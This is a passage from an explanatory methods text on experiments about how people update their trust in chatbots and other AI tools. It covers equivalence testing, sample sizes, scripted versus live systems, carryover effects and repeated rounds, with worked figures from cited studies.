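These numbers depend heavily on the published standard error, which is rounded. The confidence interval in *The Belief Update Gate* implies a standard error closer to 0.046, which would reduce 940 to about 800. A different task or less attentive participants could easily raise the number again, so a pilot study would be worthwhile.

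### Why a non-significant difference is not sameness

If the groups don't differ significantly, that doesn't show that people treat the two systems alike, because a small or noisy study will usually miss a real difference. Misreading such results is common. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles and estimate that 76% to 85% of those that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as a sign of no effect.

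In the Helsinki experiment, for example, participants learned after the main task that they had done well or badly, then chose between an AI and a human source for one last round. In the AI group, 65% stayed with the AI after good feedback and 47% after bad feedback. In the human group, 25% and 12% stayed with the human. The difference was 18 points in the AI group and 13 in the human group, and Herold and colleagues state in their summary that feedback did not alter relative reliance on the two sources. But the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point gap, calculated from their group sizes, runs from about −10 to 20 points, so feedback could matter more than twice as much for the AI as for the human, or much less.

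*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* handles such a result better. It tested whether the benefit of two kinds of explanation depended on whether the AI was right, and found an odds ratio of 0.79 with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 2.90. It concludes only that it found no evidence that explanations help more when the AI is wrong.

No study can prove that a difference is exactly zero, but a study can show that it is too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method. Researchers first choose the smallest difference they would care about, say 0.10 in the updating rate. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above 0.10 and the other to rule out one below −0.10. If both succeed, the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out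 that this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits.

The sample size follows from a similar formula. If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires 2.93 standard errors in place of 2.80 (1.645 for each one-sided test plus 1.282, because the risk of failure is split between the two tests):

people per group = 240 × 2 × (2.93 × 0.05 / 0.10)² ≈ 1,030

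If the true difference is 0.03, which most people would also call equivalent, the number rises to about 1,520 because the true difference is closer to the limit.

With the ordinary test and the equivalence test together, a study can end in four ways:

| People per group | Observed difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0.00 | −0.14 to 0.14 | −0.12 to 0.12 | Undecided |
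| 1,030 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.09 | −0.04 to 0.08 | Equivalent |
| 1,030 | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.21 | Different |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Different, but too little to matter |

In the first row, the two groups have exactly the same updating rate, but the study can't show that they are equivalent within 0.10 because, with 240 people per group, the 90% interval is always wider than the limits.

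The conclusion then depends on the choice of limits. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) stresses that researchers should fix them in advance, but notes that they are hard to justify. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) warns that researchers who define the limits in standard deviations can't run the test as normal. For an updating rate, the original units are also easier to interpret.

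The study of diagram errors by Anthis and colleagues shows how much the choice of equivalence margin matters. Participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents among those who had seen the tool fail on 10% of demonstration tasks, 24 cents at 30%, and 21 cents at 50%. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams changed bids by only 1 cent, with a standard error of 1 cent, and Anthis and colleagues report no significant effect. The 90% interval runs from about −1 to 3 cents, well inside the 5-cent margin they had set in advance for another hypothesis, so by that margin easy and hard failures had equivalent effects on bids. But raising the failure rate from 10% to 50% lowered bids by only 6 cents, so a 5-cent margin would treat almost all of that effect as negligible too.

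A limit of 0.10 for the updating rate may be stricter than a bank needs. In the earlier example, someone expects a tool to be right 70% of the time and then sees three right answers out of ten. Her belief falls by 10 points at an updating rate of 0.5 and by 12 at 0.6. Given the published slope, the extra 2 points would change her chance of delegating by about one percentage point. A bank could reasonably ignore this and accept limits of 0.20, for which about 260 people per group are enough. The stricter limit makes more sense for testing a theory that predicts identical rates.

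### Scripted and live systems

The crossed experiment uses stored answers, and critics could object that nobody uses a chatbot that way. But with a live chatbot, researchers cannot fully control accuracy, because it depends partly on the participant. Someone who writes good requests gets better answers and so has more reason to rely on the system. Biswas and colleagues scripted their assistant because fluctuations in real accuracy would have left them without a stable benchmark for belief updating.

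Tight experimental control can also make results harder to generalize. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) quotes a standard definition of external validity, which concerns whether a causal relationship holds across different people, settings, treatments and measures. The results of a scripted loan experiment with online volunteers might not hold across any of these. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* adds that tight control can make it hard to say which population the participants represent. Volunteers may not behave like professionals such as loan officers.

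The right balance between internal and external validity depends on the question. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) cites the view that internal validity comes first when researchers test a theory, while external validity may matter more when they look for empirical regularities. Whether people process a label and a text in the same way is a theoretical question, so it favours starting with a script.

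In a workable compromise, Anthis and colleagues first showed participants a scripted tool responding to someone else's requests, which fixed the error rate. Participants then bid for the chance to write their own request, as they would with a real tool, and saw the results only at the end so they couldn't learn along the way. The computer drew a random price, and participants paid it only if they had bid at least that much, so they gained nothing by bidding more or less than the chance was worth to them.

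Researchers could get closer still to real use by collecting, say, 50 live answers to each question in advance, checking them all, and showing each participant a random draw. The answers would then vary as a real model's do, and the researchers would know the accuracy of each one. A smaller group could use the live chatbot for comparison. If the two groups' updating rates are equivalent, using stored answers has probably not distorted the result.

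### When the same people use both systems

An experiment needs far fewer people if everyone uses both systems, because each person serves as their own comparison. Researchers would need 940 × (1 − *r*) people in total instead of two groups of 940, where *r* is the correlation between people's updating rates for the two systems. If *r* is 0.5, that is 470 people instead of 1,880, though each does twice as much work.

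Beliefs about the first system carry over to the second, which can distort the comparison. Suppose people would start at 70% for system A and 60% for system B if each were the first they used, and end at 80% for A and 60% for B. With a carryover of 0.3, using A first raises the starting belief about the second system by 6 points more than using B first does. The gap in starting beliefs therefore shrinks from 10 points when the systems are used first to 4 when they are used second.

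Researchers usually have half of the participants use A first and the other half B first. This prevents either system from always benefiting from its position, but it doesn't remove carryover. In the example, the average gap across both orders is 7 points instead of the true 10. Biswas and colleagues found a carryover of 0.09 when tasks came in random order. At that level, the average gap would be 9.1, which is much less worrying.

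This approach works especially badly with descriptions, because a participant who has read about both a statistical model and a chatbot will guess that the experiment compares them. In the Helsinki experiment, participants didn't learn that other sources existed until the main task was over. When people do use both systems, researchers can analyse data from the first separately as a check, then use data from the second to test how far an opinion of one AI system affects expectations of another.

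### Repeating the experiment over months

A finding about chatbots may also stop holding over time. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* lists temporal validity, or generalisation over time, as a form of external validity. In the Osaka study, students gave ChatGPT's advice less weight in 2025 than in the earlier sessions. To tell whether such a change comes from the model or from its reputation, researchers should use both the original stored answers and new answers from the current model in each new round of an experiment.

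Suppose people in the first round follow 50% of the chatbot's answers. A year later, new participants follow 44% of the same stored answers and 52% of the current model's. The stored answers haven't changed, so the 6-point fall must come from people's attitudes or from differences between the samples. Switching to the current model's answers raises the rate by 8 points. Researchers who compared only the 50% with the 52% would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

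Recruiting new participants for each round of a study shows how a chatbot's reputation changes, but not how one person's reliance develops with practice. To study that, researchers have to follow the same users for months. Some will drop out, and if they are the ones who stopped trusting the chatbot, average trust among the rest will rise even if nobody's opinion has improved. Researchers should therefore keep asking people about their beliefs after they stop using the chatbot.

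Colleagues also influence one another over such a period. In Ahana Biswas's simulation, the score for overreliance was about 0.30 when people could not see their peers accept AI answers unchecked, and about 0.51 when seeing this made them more willing to do the same. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not observed behaviour. But if the effect exists, giving half of a branch's loan officers a chatbot and the other half a classifier would make the difference between the two groups harder to detect. Assigning whole branches to one tool avoids this, but with ten officers per branch and a correlation of just 0.05 between their updating rates, the trial would need 1.45 times as many people, or about 1,360 per group instead of 940.

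Researchers who run repeated rounds may also be tempted to stop as soon as a difference becomes significant. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated checking for significance 100 times as data accumulated. Stopping at the first significant result produced a false alarm in 37.6% of studies with no real effect, while a method built for repeated checking kept the rate at 2.2%. A study with monthly rounds should either use such a method or fix the number of rounds at the start.
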